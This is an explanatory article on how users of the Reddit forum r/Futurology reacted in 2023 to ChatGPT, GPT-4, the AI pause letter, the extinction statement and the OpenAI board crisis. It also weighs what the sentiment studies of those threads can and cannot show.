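# r/Futurology in 2023: reactions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and extinction warnings

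## What was r/Futurology in 2023, and what can its threads show?

r/Futurology is a large forum on the website Reddit where people discuss the future of technology and society. Reddit's name for such a forum is a subreddit: it keeps to one subject and has its own rules and volunteer moderators. In 2023 its users had a great deal of news about artificial intelligence to react to. People who describe those reactions often sort them into fear for jobs, fear for human survival, and dismissal of AI hype, meaning claims about AI that a speaker thinks exaggerated, often for commercial gain. Whether that description is right depends partly on who used the forum, and on how much anyone can learn from a Reddit thread.

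The main events were these:

- On 30 November 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request.
- On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.
- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
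- On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
- On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days (the OpenAI board crisis).

### The forum and its moderators

A Reddit user named Xenophon1 started r/Futurology in December 2011. It was still fairly small in April 2014, with 163,000 subscribers and 28 moderators, according to Alfonso's *Meet Reddit's newest 'front page' community, r/futurology*. It grew because of a dispute in another subreddit. Reddit at that time automatically subscribed new users to a set of "default" subreddits, whose links had a good chance of reaching the site's front page. r/technology, which had more than 5 million subscribers, lost its default status that April after two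 users discovered that a bot was filtering out headlines with words such as "NSA" and "Bitcoin". Reddit's administrators then doubled the number of defaults from 25 to 50, which *Virality trends in reddit's default subreddits* (Olson, 2014) dates to 7 May. The Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, listed r/Futurology among the additions.

The forum grew very fast after that. In 2015 a moderator who posts as mind_bomber said it had over 3.5 million subscribers, more than twenty times the figure of the year before. Another moderator, Lugh, said close to 20 million and, much later, 21 million, so about 20 million is a reasonable guess for 2023. The subscriber count is a poor measure of readership, though, because Reddit itself signed up many of those accounts, and accounts abandoned years ago can still count.

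In 2014, the forum described its subject as "evidence-based speculation about the development of humanity, technology, and civilization". The version Alfonso quoted a few weeks earlier lacks the word "evidence-based". The forum's tone seems to have been cheerful. Eight of its ten most popular posts up to then were weekly picture summaries of science news, and mind_bomber mentions public question-and-answer sessions with guests such as Peter Diamandis and Kevin Kelly, both technological optimists. Millions of people joined later, and the mood may have changed.

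Published accounts describe how r/Futurology's moderators worked in 2014 better than they describe what the moderators allowed in 2023. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) reports that most subreddits are governed by the founder and the moderators whom the founder appoints, who often display the rules at the side of the main page. r/Futurology's moderators at first voted on every deletion and ban, but they stopped once the forum passed 100,000 subscribers. Xenophon1 explained that software then deleted some comments automatically but left submissions alone unless they linked to banned websites, and that the moderators voted only on major decisions and unclear cases. An undated application form for r/Futurology moderators lists deciding policy, enforcing rules and dealing with the community among the duties, and asks for an account at least six months old. A small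 group of volunteers therefore had real power over what stayed visible and could change the rules.

### How a thread works, and why headlines matter so much

A thread opens with a submission, usually a link to a news story or a question. Other users comment underneath and reply to one another. Anyone with an account can upvote a submission or comment, which adds one to its score, or downvote it, which subtracts one. Reddit sorts submissions and comments roughly by score (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017, *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*). Its default ranking of submissions also considers age, so new ones can displace old ones.

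Visitors therefore see a ranked list of titles first, and many get no further. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger asked Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged every click, page and vote on the site. They followed 309 people for a year, to July 2016. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and 73% of the time they voted without first opening either the content or the comments. Most participants (84%) opened something on fewer than half of the pages they loaded. Users were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

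The participants were volunteers, and the study covers all of Reddit some seven years before 2023, so the exact percentages may not apply to r/Futurology, but the mechanism probably does. If people vote mainly on titles, and votes decide which threads other people see, then the wording of headlines strongly influences what gets discussed on a forum full of news links. Submitters may also rewrite the newspaper's headline, and Horne and colleagues cite research on r/worldnews, another large subreddit, in which articles tended to become more popular when they did.

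Which posts become popular also depends a good deal on luck. Horne and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that about half of the posts that became popular on Reddit had gone unnoticed when first submitted. A neglected thread about an event is therefore weak evidence that users did not care about it. A month with many threads about job losses may mostly reflect heavy news coverage of the subject.

### Who posted there

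Mentzer, Price and Singh (2024) give the best picture of who opened the threads in *Analyzing reddit discourse surrounding generative AI*. They looked for subreddits about AI using Google, Reddit's own search and ChatGPT, and listed 41. They then collected 5.4 million submissions by 1.2 million users from these subreddits, dating from Reddit's founding in 2005 to September 2023.

| Subreddit | Submissions | People who posted them | Average per person |
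|---|---|---|---|
| r/technology | 2,138,703 | 538,228 | 3.97 |
| r/science | 881,215 | 230,103 | 3.83 |
| r/programming | 585,369 | 131,229 | 4.46 |
| r/Futurology | 294,342 | 70,308 | 4.19 |
| r/ChatGPT | 88,069 | 54,844 | 1.61 |

r/Futurology comes fourth of the 41 by number of submissions. Over the life of the forum its total works out at nearly 70 a day. The average of about 4.2 per person could easily hide a few very busy posters, since the busiest account in the whole collection made 33,027 submissions. All of these are totals for many years, with no separate figure for 2023, and they leave out everyone who only commented.

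Mentzer and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort the 41 subreddits into 12 groups, based on which ones had many posters in common. They linked each user to every subreddit where that user had posted a submission, and weighted each link by how often the user had posted there. The program put r/Futurology together with r/singularity, a forum about the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence, and r/DarkFuturology, a forum for bleaker forecasts.

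The program used only records of who posted where, not what they wrote, so its grouping doesn't show that r/Futurology's users shared the hopes of one neighbour or the gloom of the other. Two people who posted in all three forums could have disagreed about everything. The average user also posted in only 1.23 of the 41 subreddits, so at most 23% of users posted in more than one.

The paper does analyse content, but from a different set of forums. Mentzer and colleagues collected the titles of 141,988 submissions to eight subreddits about generative AI, 72.5% of them from r/ChatGPT. They ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by shared words so that researchers can label the subjects. Most of the topics concerned how to use the tools. They also used software to classify texts as positive, neutral or negative, and got an average sentiment of +0.079 on a scale from −1 to +1.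 From this they conclude that Reddit users generally view AI favourably and that no vocal group of critics opposes them.

That conclusion is too broad for the data and gives little guidance about r/Futurology. An average of +0.079 is barely above neutral, and people who join a forum about ChatGPT mostly want to use ChatGPT. The two audiences also seem to differ in the paper's map of the network, where the Futurology group lies close to r/technology and the generative-AI group is among those farthest away. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) examined comments and found more interest in AI's social implications on r/Futurology than on the technology forums.

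### What votes and comments leave out

People without strong feelings about AI and employment are likely to scroll past a story on the subject, so the comments come disproportionately from people who have them. Glenski and colleagues warn that views on Reddit are not broadly representative of the general public. Most readers don't vote or comment. About half of the participants in Glenski and colleagues' study voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site, even though they were keen enough to install a research tool. r/Futurology had about 20 million subscribers, so even a thread with several thousand comments records a tiny, self-selected part of the audience.

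Votes capture reactions from people who never write comments, but it is hard to know what a vote means. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), which covers r/Futurology and 79 other subreddits, treats highly upvoted content as a sign of the behaviour that a community wants. This is reasonable for studying norms, but an upvote can equally mean agreement, amusement, thanks for a useful link, or a wish that more people would see something alarming. Users have argued for years about what votes mean. One of the sample subreddit rules in *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) reads "The downvote button is NOT a disagree button", which implies that people were using it as one. A high score on a comment that predicts mass unemployment therefore shows that it was well received by the people who voted, but not how many of them believed the prediction.

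Early comments also have longer to collect votes, and once a comment is near the top, more people see it and can vote for it. Horne and colleagues tested timing and many other features on 582,000 comments from 11 subreddits in 2013. They found that the effect of timing varied between communities and was more complicated than earlier research had suggested. r/Futurology was not in their sample, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Of the categories of features they tested, emotional tone best predicted a comment's score. Comments by users with a "flair", a small badge next to the username, also often ended up on top, even where users could give themselves the badge. The top comment in a thread is therefore a poor guide to the typical one.

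Threads are also missing comments that users deleted or moderators removed for breaking the rules, and researchers usually drop whatever is left of them. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, a study of 39 subreddits, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) excluded every post marked "removed" or "deleted" to protect users' privacy, as well as posts of fewer than five words. Both choices are sensible, but the losses are unlikely to be random. A one-line sneer at AI hype is more likely to break a rule about civility or effort, or to fall below a minimum length, than a long, worried paragraph about jobs. If so, studies of the remaining posts will tend to understate how dismissive users were. No one seems to have measured this for r/Futurology.

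Still, the threads show which arguments were circulating and roughly when. Comparisons between months or topics within the forum are safer than claims about what share of users held a view, because many of the biases affect both sides about equally. These comparisons still need some care when the news or the moderators' rules changed in between.

### The June 2023 protests

The record also has a gap in the middle of the year. In June 2023, moderators across Reddit closed their forums to protest the company's decision to charge some outside apps for its application programming interface (API), which lets other software read and post on the site. Fortune (2023) counted nearly 7,200 closed subreddits on 12 June, with only 15 of the 88 largest still visible. Most planned to reopen after 48 hours, but Android Authority's *Here are some of the major subreddits that will stay down indefinitely*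 (2023), published on 13 June, lists r/Futurology first among popular forums that would stay closed until further notice.

The article doesn't say when the forum reopened, but it did reopen, since Lugh describes later spending more than a year using it to promote futurology.today, a sister site outside Reddit with the same moderators. The closure began two weeks after the extinction statement, too late to affect the first reactions, but it would have cut short any longer discussion. A dip in activity in mid-June is therefore not evidence that interest in AI had faded.

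The new prices also made Reddit harder to study. *Reddit blackout announcements*, a collection of notices from 5,351 subreddits on the eve and first day of the protest, points out that researchers can no longer gather material as they did without outside funding. Other ways of collecting data remained available for a time, and Mentzer and colleagues still had submissions up to September. But the published studies of r/Futurology's comments cover only the first half of 2023, so they are most useful for reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and can't show how users reacted to the OpenAI board crisis in November.

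## How did users respond to ChatGPT and GPT-4?

The best evidence about r/Futurology's reaction is a set of 1,498 comments from the six months after ChatGPT's release. More of them were negative about AI than positive, but it is hard to tell whether the negative commenters feared AI or thought it overrated.

### What was new about the two models

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI had trained on a very large collection of text and computer code. GPT-3.5 was a revision of an earlier model, so the technology was not entirely new, but using it by typing requests in ordinary language was new to most people. ChatGPT had over 100 million users by January 2023, according to *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit*. GPT-4 followed on 14 March. It could take in images as well as text and gave more accurate answers, but ChatGPT users had to pay for a subscription to get it.

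Many people who had an opinion about ChatGPT had never used it. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* cites a May 2023 survey in which most Americans had heard of it but few had tried it. In *My Thoughts on ChatGPT*, Newport describes how people online were first amused by its clever answers, then worried about cheating and lost jobs, and finally, within months, called on world leaders to act. He was writing about the internet in general, but r/Futurology's users were reading much of the same news.

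### What the comments show

Qi and colleagues searched Reddit for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Midjourney", "LLM" and "AI". After removing duplicates and posts by bots, they had 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. Their topic model sorted these into 232 topics, and they named the biggest ones from their keywords. They then used GPT-3.5 to label every comment as positive, neutral or negative. The study later appeared in the journal Telematics and Informatics.

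The largest topic, with 1,488 comments (4.4% of the total), was whether AI is conscious or intelligent. Job automation came tenth with 581 (1.7%), though some of the smaller topics may also concern work. The ten largest topics together cover only 29% of the comments. AI consciousness and job automation both drew more negative comments than positive ones, while comments about using AI for games or writing good prompts leaned positive.

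The ten subreddits with the most comments differed a good deal in mood:

| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | Researchers' grouping | More common sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | tech | positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | tech | negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 846 | tech | positive |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | non-tech | negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 727 | tech | negative |
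| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | tech | negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 736 | tech | positive |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 740 | non-tech | positive |
| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | tech | positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | non-tech | negative |

r/Futurology's comments came from 1,020 different people, so a handful of very active users can't have written more than about a third of them. On r/aiwars, a forum for arguments about AI, the average author wrote nearly five. The negative lean on r/Futurology therefore probably reflects a fairly wide range of commenters.

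Mentzer and colleagues found that r/Futurology and r/singularity shared many posters. Comments on the two forums still leaned in opposite directions, possibly because r/singularity mostly attracts people who are already keen on AI, while r/Futurology's very large audience includes many who came for news about energy, medicine or space.

Qi and colleagues also report that users of r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets, a stock-trading forum, showed more interest in AI's social implications, whereas those of r/technology and r/ArtificialInteligence concentrated on technical advances. Their charts of each forum's topics and sentiment do not give percentages, so the size of these differences is unclear.

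### How much weight the study can bear

Two researchers checked GPT-3.5's labels by labelling 200 randomly chosen comments by hand. GPT-3.5 scored 0.7 on F1, a measure that combines how often the labels it applied were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect score is 1, so the model made quite a lot of mistakes. The researchers also disagreed with each other on some comments, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

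A random sample of 200 would contain only about nine comments from r/Futurology, so the check provides almost no evidence of how accurate the labels were there. The model could have mislabeled sarcasm or in-jokes more often on one forum than on another. If r/Futurology's negative comments only narrowly outnumbered its positive ones, errors of this size could have produced the result.

A bigger problem is that a negative label doesn't show what a user believed. Someone who expected to lose their job to AI, someone who thought chatbots were useless and someone who was annoyed with OpenAI would probably all get one. The negative lean is some evidence that r/Futurology wasn't full of uncritical enthusiasts, but it is equally consistent with fear for jobs, fear for human survival and dismissal of AI hype.

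Qi and colleagues compared seven "tech" subreddits with three "non-tech" ones, using software that counts emotional words. Comments in the tech forums contained more words for both positive and negative emotions, so the researchers called those forums more polarized. This is the study's most widely reported finding, but it describes groups of forums and shouldn't be read as a finding about r/Futurology. r/Futurology supplied 1,498 of the 3,250 non-tech comments, or 46%. The rest came from r/wallstreetbets and from r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog popular with people interested in rationality. These three audiences have little obvious in common, and a forum about future technology is an odd choice for the non-tech group.

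A University of Rochester article publicising the research, *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?*, names r/Futurology as an example of a non-tech forum and says comments on such forums tended to treat AI as a positive force. However, r/Futurology's own comments leaned negative. The word counts don't support the article's claim either, since the tech forums had the more positive tone.

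The reaction to GPT-4 is also difficult to separate from the reaction to ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues connect a surge of online discussion in April 2023 with the release of GPT-4, but GPT-4 came out in mid-March. The pause letter appeared between the release and the surge, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was also in the news that spring, so the surge has other possible causes. Because the results for each forum combine all six months, they can't show whether r/Futurology became more worried, more impressed or more bored after GPT-4.

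### How Reddit users discussed AI and work before ChatGPT

*Framing and Feelings on Social Media* (Ocal and Crowston, 2024) analysed 998 post titles and 16,611 comments about AI from 15 subreddits, including r/Futurology, r/singularity and r/technology. The paper came out in April 2024 and mentions ChatGPT, but it does not cover the reaction to ChatGPT's release. The posts date from 2013 to 3 July 2022, almost five months before the release.

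Ocal and Crowston focused on three clusters of posts about work: AI's general effects on society, AI taking over tasks, and job loss. Overall, 58% of posts and comments were positive and 42% negative. Even in the job-loss cluster, only 46% were negative. Of the five emotions they report, curiosity was the most common (32%) and fear the least (7%). The five percentages add up to about 100%, so they seem to be shares of those emotions rather than of everything people wrote.

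The job-loss cluster is narrower than its name suggests. Its most typical words include "banking", "tellers" and "atm", and one of its examples is a headline about Deutsche Bank's chief executive hinting that machines could replace half the bank's workers. Relaxed comments from the 2010s about bank tellers are weak evidence of how people would feel once a chatbot could write their reports.

r/Futurology may have been cheerful before ChatGPT and gloomy afterwards, but the two studies can't establish this. Ocal and Crowston give no separate figures for r/Futurology, which was one of 15 forums they studied. Their software had learned to judge sentiment from film reviews and had to label every comment positive or negative, whereas GPT-3.5, used in the other study, could also answer "neutral". Some of the difference between the studies might come from the software.

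The older study is more useful for its account of what people argued. Ocal and Crowston read 200 comments closely and found most of the positions people later took in 2023. Some users expected new industries to replace the old jobs. Others wanted a basic income or laws requiring firms to employ humans, and some thought that people need work to have a purpose. People were already arguing about jobs before ChatGPT, which probably made the issue feel more urgent.

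### Would AI replace office workers?

No published account seems to describe particular r/Futurology threads about jobs from these months. Qi and colleagues print an example comment for each of the ten largest topics but don't name the subreddits, so the examples show arguments that were circulating on Reddit but may not have come from r/Futurology.

Worries about jobs start from a change in what machines can do. Earlier automation mostly took over routine tasks that programmers could reduce to explicit rules, including much clerical work. Analysts and writers seemed safer because nobody could write down the rules for most of their work, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need those rules. As Ocal and Crowston recount, Frey and Osborne estimated in 2017 that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. ChatGPT made this easier to believe because anyone could watch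 it draft an email. The keywords for Qi and colleagues' job topic include "replace", "white" and "collar".

The user who wrote the example comment for that topic disagrees, saying that people have made the same prediction about every disruptive technology. The user expects workers to move into managing what AI produces, and says people would invent more jobs if all the existing ones disappeared. Some economists make a similar argument more cautiously. Ocal and Crowston cite a 2020 MIT report for the argument that new goods and services need workers, as when computers created work for software developers and systems analysts.

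History supports this reply, but new jobs only help displaced workers if they appear soon enough and AI can't do them too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that some economists consider it plausible or even likely that AI will displace jobs faster than new ones appear. Even when total demand for labour holds up, people who can't move into the new work can be unemployed for a long time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, describes the crux as whether AI takes over some of a worker's tasks or replaces the worker.

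Pay can also fall without mass unemployment. In a February 2023 Fortune article, Prakash reported on an economist who had earlier forecast that AI would take over half of US jobs. The economist now compared ChatGPT to Uber's disruption of the taxi industry and thought wages could fall. Ocal and Crowston mention that the share of US adults working as drivers tripled after Uber and Lyft arrived. If office work changed in the same way, the optimists would be right about the number of jobs, but many workers would still be worse off.

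People describing their own work reported mixed effects from AI. *Future-Proof AI Act*, by Rao, Zhou and colleagues, used a language model to extract over 6,000 relevant anecdotes from 20 subreddits for occupations such as writing, nursing, law and teaching, covering December 2022 to July 2024. r/Futurology was not among them. Some people had lost work, including a freelance writer whose biggest client switched to ChatGPT, but the researchers conclude that AI changed jobs more often than it abolished them. Anecdotes can't establish how common either outcome was, and the language model may have misclassified some opinions as experiences. Still, the anecdotes come from people describing what they say happened to them, whereas comments on r/Futurology are more likely to be forecasts.

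Job loss was only one of many worries. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2023) cites a Pew survey in which 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. About one in five of those gave job loss as the main reason, or roughly 7% of everyone surveyed. On education subreddits, *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) assigned 0.9% of the discussion to a topic about AI replacing whole professions. By comparison, r/Futurology's interest in social effects seems particular to the forum, though it may reflect the news stories people submitted as much as their own fears.

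### Do chatbots only rearrange words?

In another example comment from Qi and colleagues' paper, a user argues that GPT-4 can relay information without understanding it, "just tossing around words in an organized manner", and calls AI a marketing buzzword. People often express this view with the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings likely words together without grasping what they mean. Qi and colleagues mention the phrase when they discuss the limitations of AI that users raised on five negative-leaning subreddits, including r/Futurology. The study offers no more direct evidence that the forum's users dismissed AI hype.

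The comment makes two claims. One is that the system has no conscious thoughts. The other is that, because it doesn't understand its subject, it should fail on problems that differ from the examples it has seen. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and only the second bears on whether AI could do someone's job.

The usual reply is that capability matters more than understanding. An employer who needs a contract summarised cares whether the summary is accurate, and may not care whether the software knows what a contract is. None of the paper's example comments contains this reply, so it is unclear how often r/Futurology's users made it. A client of the freelance writer in Rao and colleagues' collection gave a blunter version. He admitted that the AI's work was not nearly as good as the writer's, but he couldn't ignore the difference in cost.

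Sceptics in 2023 could reasonably answer that mistakes matter. A software engineer in the same collection reported getting three to five times as much done with AI tools, but said that a lot of the code was subtly wrong at first and that it took experience to notice. As long as this was true, an expert still had to check the work, and the models' lack of understanding (if that was the cause) mattered in practice. But the sceptics' answer depends on how often the models fail, which can change from one model to the next.

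The models have since improved so much that the claim about performance looks wrong. By late 2026 AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved well-known open problems in mathematics. People can still argue about whether the systems understand anything, but "it only rearranges words" is no longer a good reason for an office worker to feel safe. The argument about jobs is less settled, and research on employment lags behind the technology. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that the widespread losses people feared from the AI tools of the 2010s had not happened, and that data on the newer tools were too scarce to show a trend. Some kinds of work do show signs of harm. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate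 that demand for automation-prone roles fell by 21% after ChatGPT, and *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* links exposure to AI with unemployment. The people who expected office jobs to disappear quickly were probably too pessimistic about the first few years, but those who replied that new work always appears were relying on the history of machines that could do much less.

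## How did users receive the pause letter, the extinction statement and the OpenAI crisis?

Published accounts describe only one r/Futurology thread about these three events, a popular one on the pause letter. The public argument over the extinction statement and the OpenAI board crisis is well documented, but the reactions of the forum's users are not.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months by every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them.

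The main reason the pause letter gave was that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter also asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs ("including the fulfilling ones"), build minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. It covered fears of both unemployment and extinction, so a thread about the letter is not necessarily about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

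The letter is dated 22 March, but most of the public reaction began on 28 March, when a user posted about it on r/Futurology. Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet trends, records about 11,200 upvotes for the post in two days. One comment on the post, which the entry describes as sceptical, gained about 4,400. The entry doesn't explain what the commenter doubted. They may have thought the danger was exaggerated, or thought it was serious but doubted that any company would stop.

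These figures show that the letter was big news on the forum and that a sceptical comment was popular with many people who read the thread. They don't mean that 11,200 people supported the letter and 4,400 opposed it, because an upvote need not mean agreement. People could also vote for both the post and the comment, and anyone who voted on the title alone never saw the comment.

### Objections to the letter

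Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the letter was "dripping with #Aihype", according to Know Your Meme. She also objected to the Future of Life Institute, which she called a "longtermist operation". Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to the interests of the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that gave critics the phrase "stochastic parrots", and the letter cites that paper first among its evidence of AI's risks. She and her co-authors responded with a joint statement. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors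 of Stochastic Parrots*, they blame the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

One of those co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4. Another researcher whose work the letter cites, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, told Reuters that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

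The organisers replied on 31 March in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many people expected, but admitted they might be wrong. They also gave an example of a risk that didn't depend on this assumption. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons. The organisers suggested defining "more powerful" by a limit on the computation used in training. They also said that present and future harms both deserved work.

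That last reply is convincing about laws, which can cover both kinds of harm, but less convincing about public attention, which is limited. The organisers' assumption about capability has held up better than the critics' description of human-competitive AI as imaginary, but the critics' argument about present harms never depended on that description. Bender called the letter hype but thought AI was already doing serious damage. The r/Futurology users who dismissed the letter may also have thought that AI mattered.

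Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationality forum LessWrong, made the opposite objection in TIME on 29 March, writing that the letter was "asking for too little". He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. If he was right, a six-month pause would achieve very little unless it led to something longer. The Future of Life Institute expected the necessary rules to take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would build political support for them.

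Other critics thought a pause would mostly help OpenAI's competitors. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis pointed out that GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a limit set at its level would restrain OpenAI while other companies, including some that employed signatories, improved their products. Elon Musk's signature added to this suspicion, because he had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also reports that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company".

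Another worry was that other countries would catch up during a pause. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching a system they can't control. The first point is reasonable for a six-month pause, but the letter asked for at least six months, and a longer pause is harder to justify if rivals keep working. The institute argued more convincingly that each company might want to slow down but fear losing ground, and that a public promise by all of them would remove that fear. This works only if the companies trust each other to keep the promise, or if someone can check. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and didn't take the regulatory problems seriously. Two months later, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*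 noted that no pause had followed.

The list of signatures was also unreliable at first. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some prominent names were fake and that some real signatories had backed away from their positions. The fake names included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The Future of Life Institute said that someone had shared the letter before its planned release and others had then maliciously added names. It tightened its checks and said that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The fake signatures mattered because much of the letter's influence came from who had signed it, though they have no bearing on whether its argument is sound.

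### Why people signed

A genuine signature is also weak evidence of what the signer believed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Another, who stayed anonymous, hadn't read the whole letter.

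People signed the pause letter because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter provided "some cover" for this and had slowed companies down a little, though he admitted there was no way to know. Others wanted to put pressure on regulators or get the public's attention. Signatories worried about misinformation, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and weapons. Many worried about jobs, and a few worried mainly about human survival.

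About three quarters of the people contacted didn't contribute, and the sample excludes everyone who refused to sign, so the interviews don't show how common each motive was. They do show that experts who signed the letter had very different reasons for supporting a pause, and the same was probably true of the anonymous users who upvoted a link to it.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request for a pause or any other policy, which probably made it easier to sign.

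The signatories of the extinction statement included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed. No leaders of Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the pause letter in March. Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

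No published account seems to describe r/Futurology's threads about the extinction statement. Qi and colleagues' data include comments from the first nine days after the statement, but their paper gives no separate figures for that period.

Executives of the major AI companies had not signed the pause letter, so their support for the May statement raised a new question about why people would warn that their own product might kill everyone. One answer was that the warning was marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors like powerful products. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, extended the argument to academics,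 who also benefit when the public thinks their subject is important.

Critics also suspected that the companies wanted to influence the law. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, noted that the Center's funding was opaque and wondered whether its campaign was connected with executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook, he pointed out, had asked for regulation and were then included in the discussions when governments wrote the rules. The Los Angeles Times asked the Center who funded it and got no immediate answer. *Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI, reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, pointed out that some signatories ran the companies and could have paused development themselves. It also reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

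The organisers didn't directly answer the accusation of marketing. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* stressed the variety of the signatories, who included philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic experts from more than two dozen countries. It also said that AI posed other urgent risks, including bias and misinformation, and supported a proposal to make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause.

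The Center's support for liability is fairly good evidence that it was not simply lobbying for the companies, since few companies would want to pay for every harm their products cause. That support is not evidence of what the executives wanted, and commercial motives are plausible in their case. Such motives explain Hinton's signature less well, since he had left Google that year to speak freely. An executive could also both believe the warning and benefit from it, and the risk could be real whatever the executives' motives.

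Some signatories of the extinction statement didn't mean what the headlines suggested. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, wrote two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, risks he considered serious but no reason to panic. Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

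### The OpenAI board crisis

Unusually, OpenAI was controlled in 2023 by a non-profit board whose duty was to the organisation's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chairman and resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

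Talks over the weekend about bringing Altman back failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman, but he signed the letter too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board that kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one.

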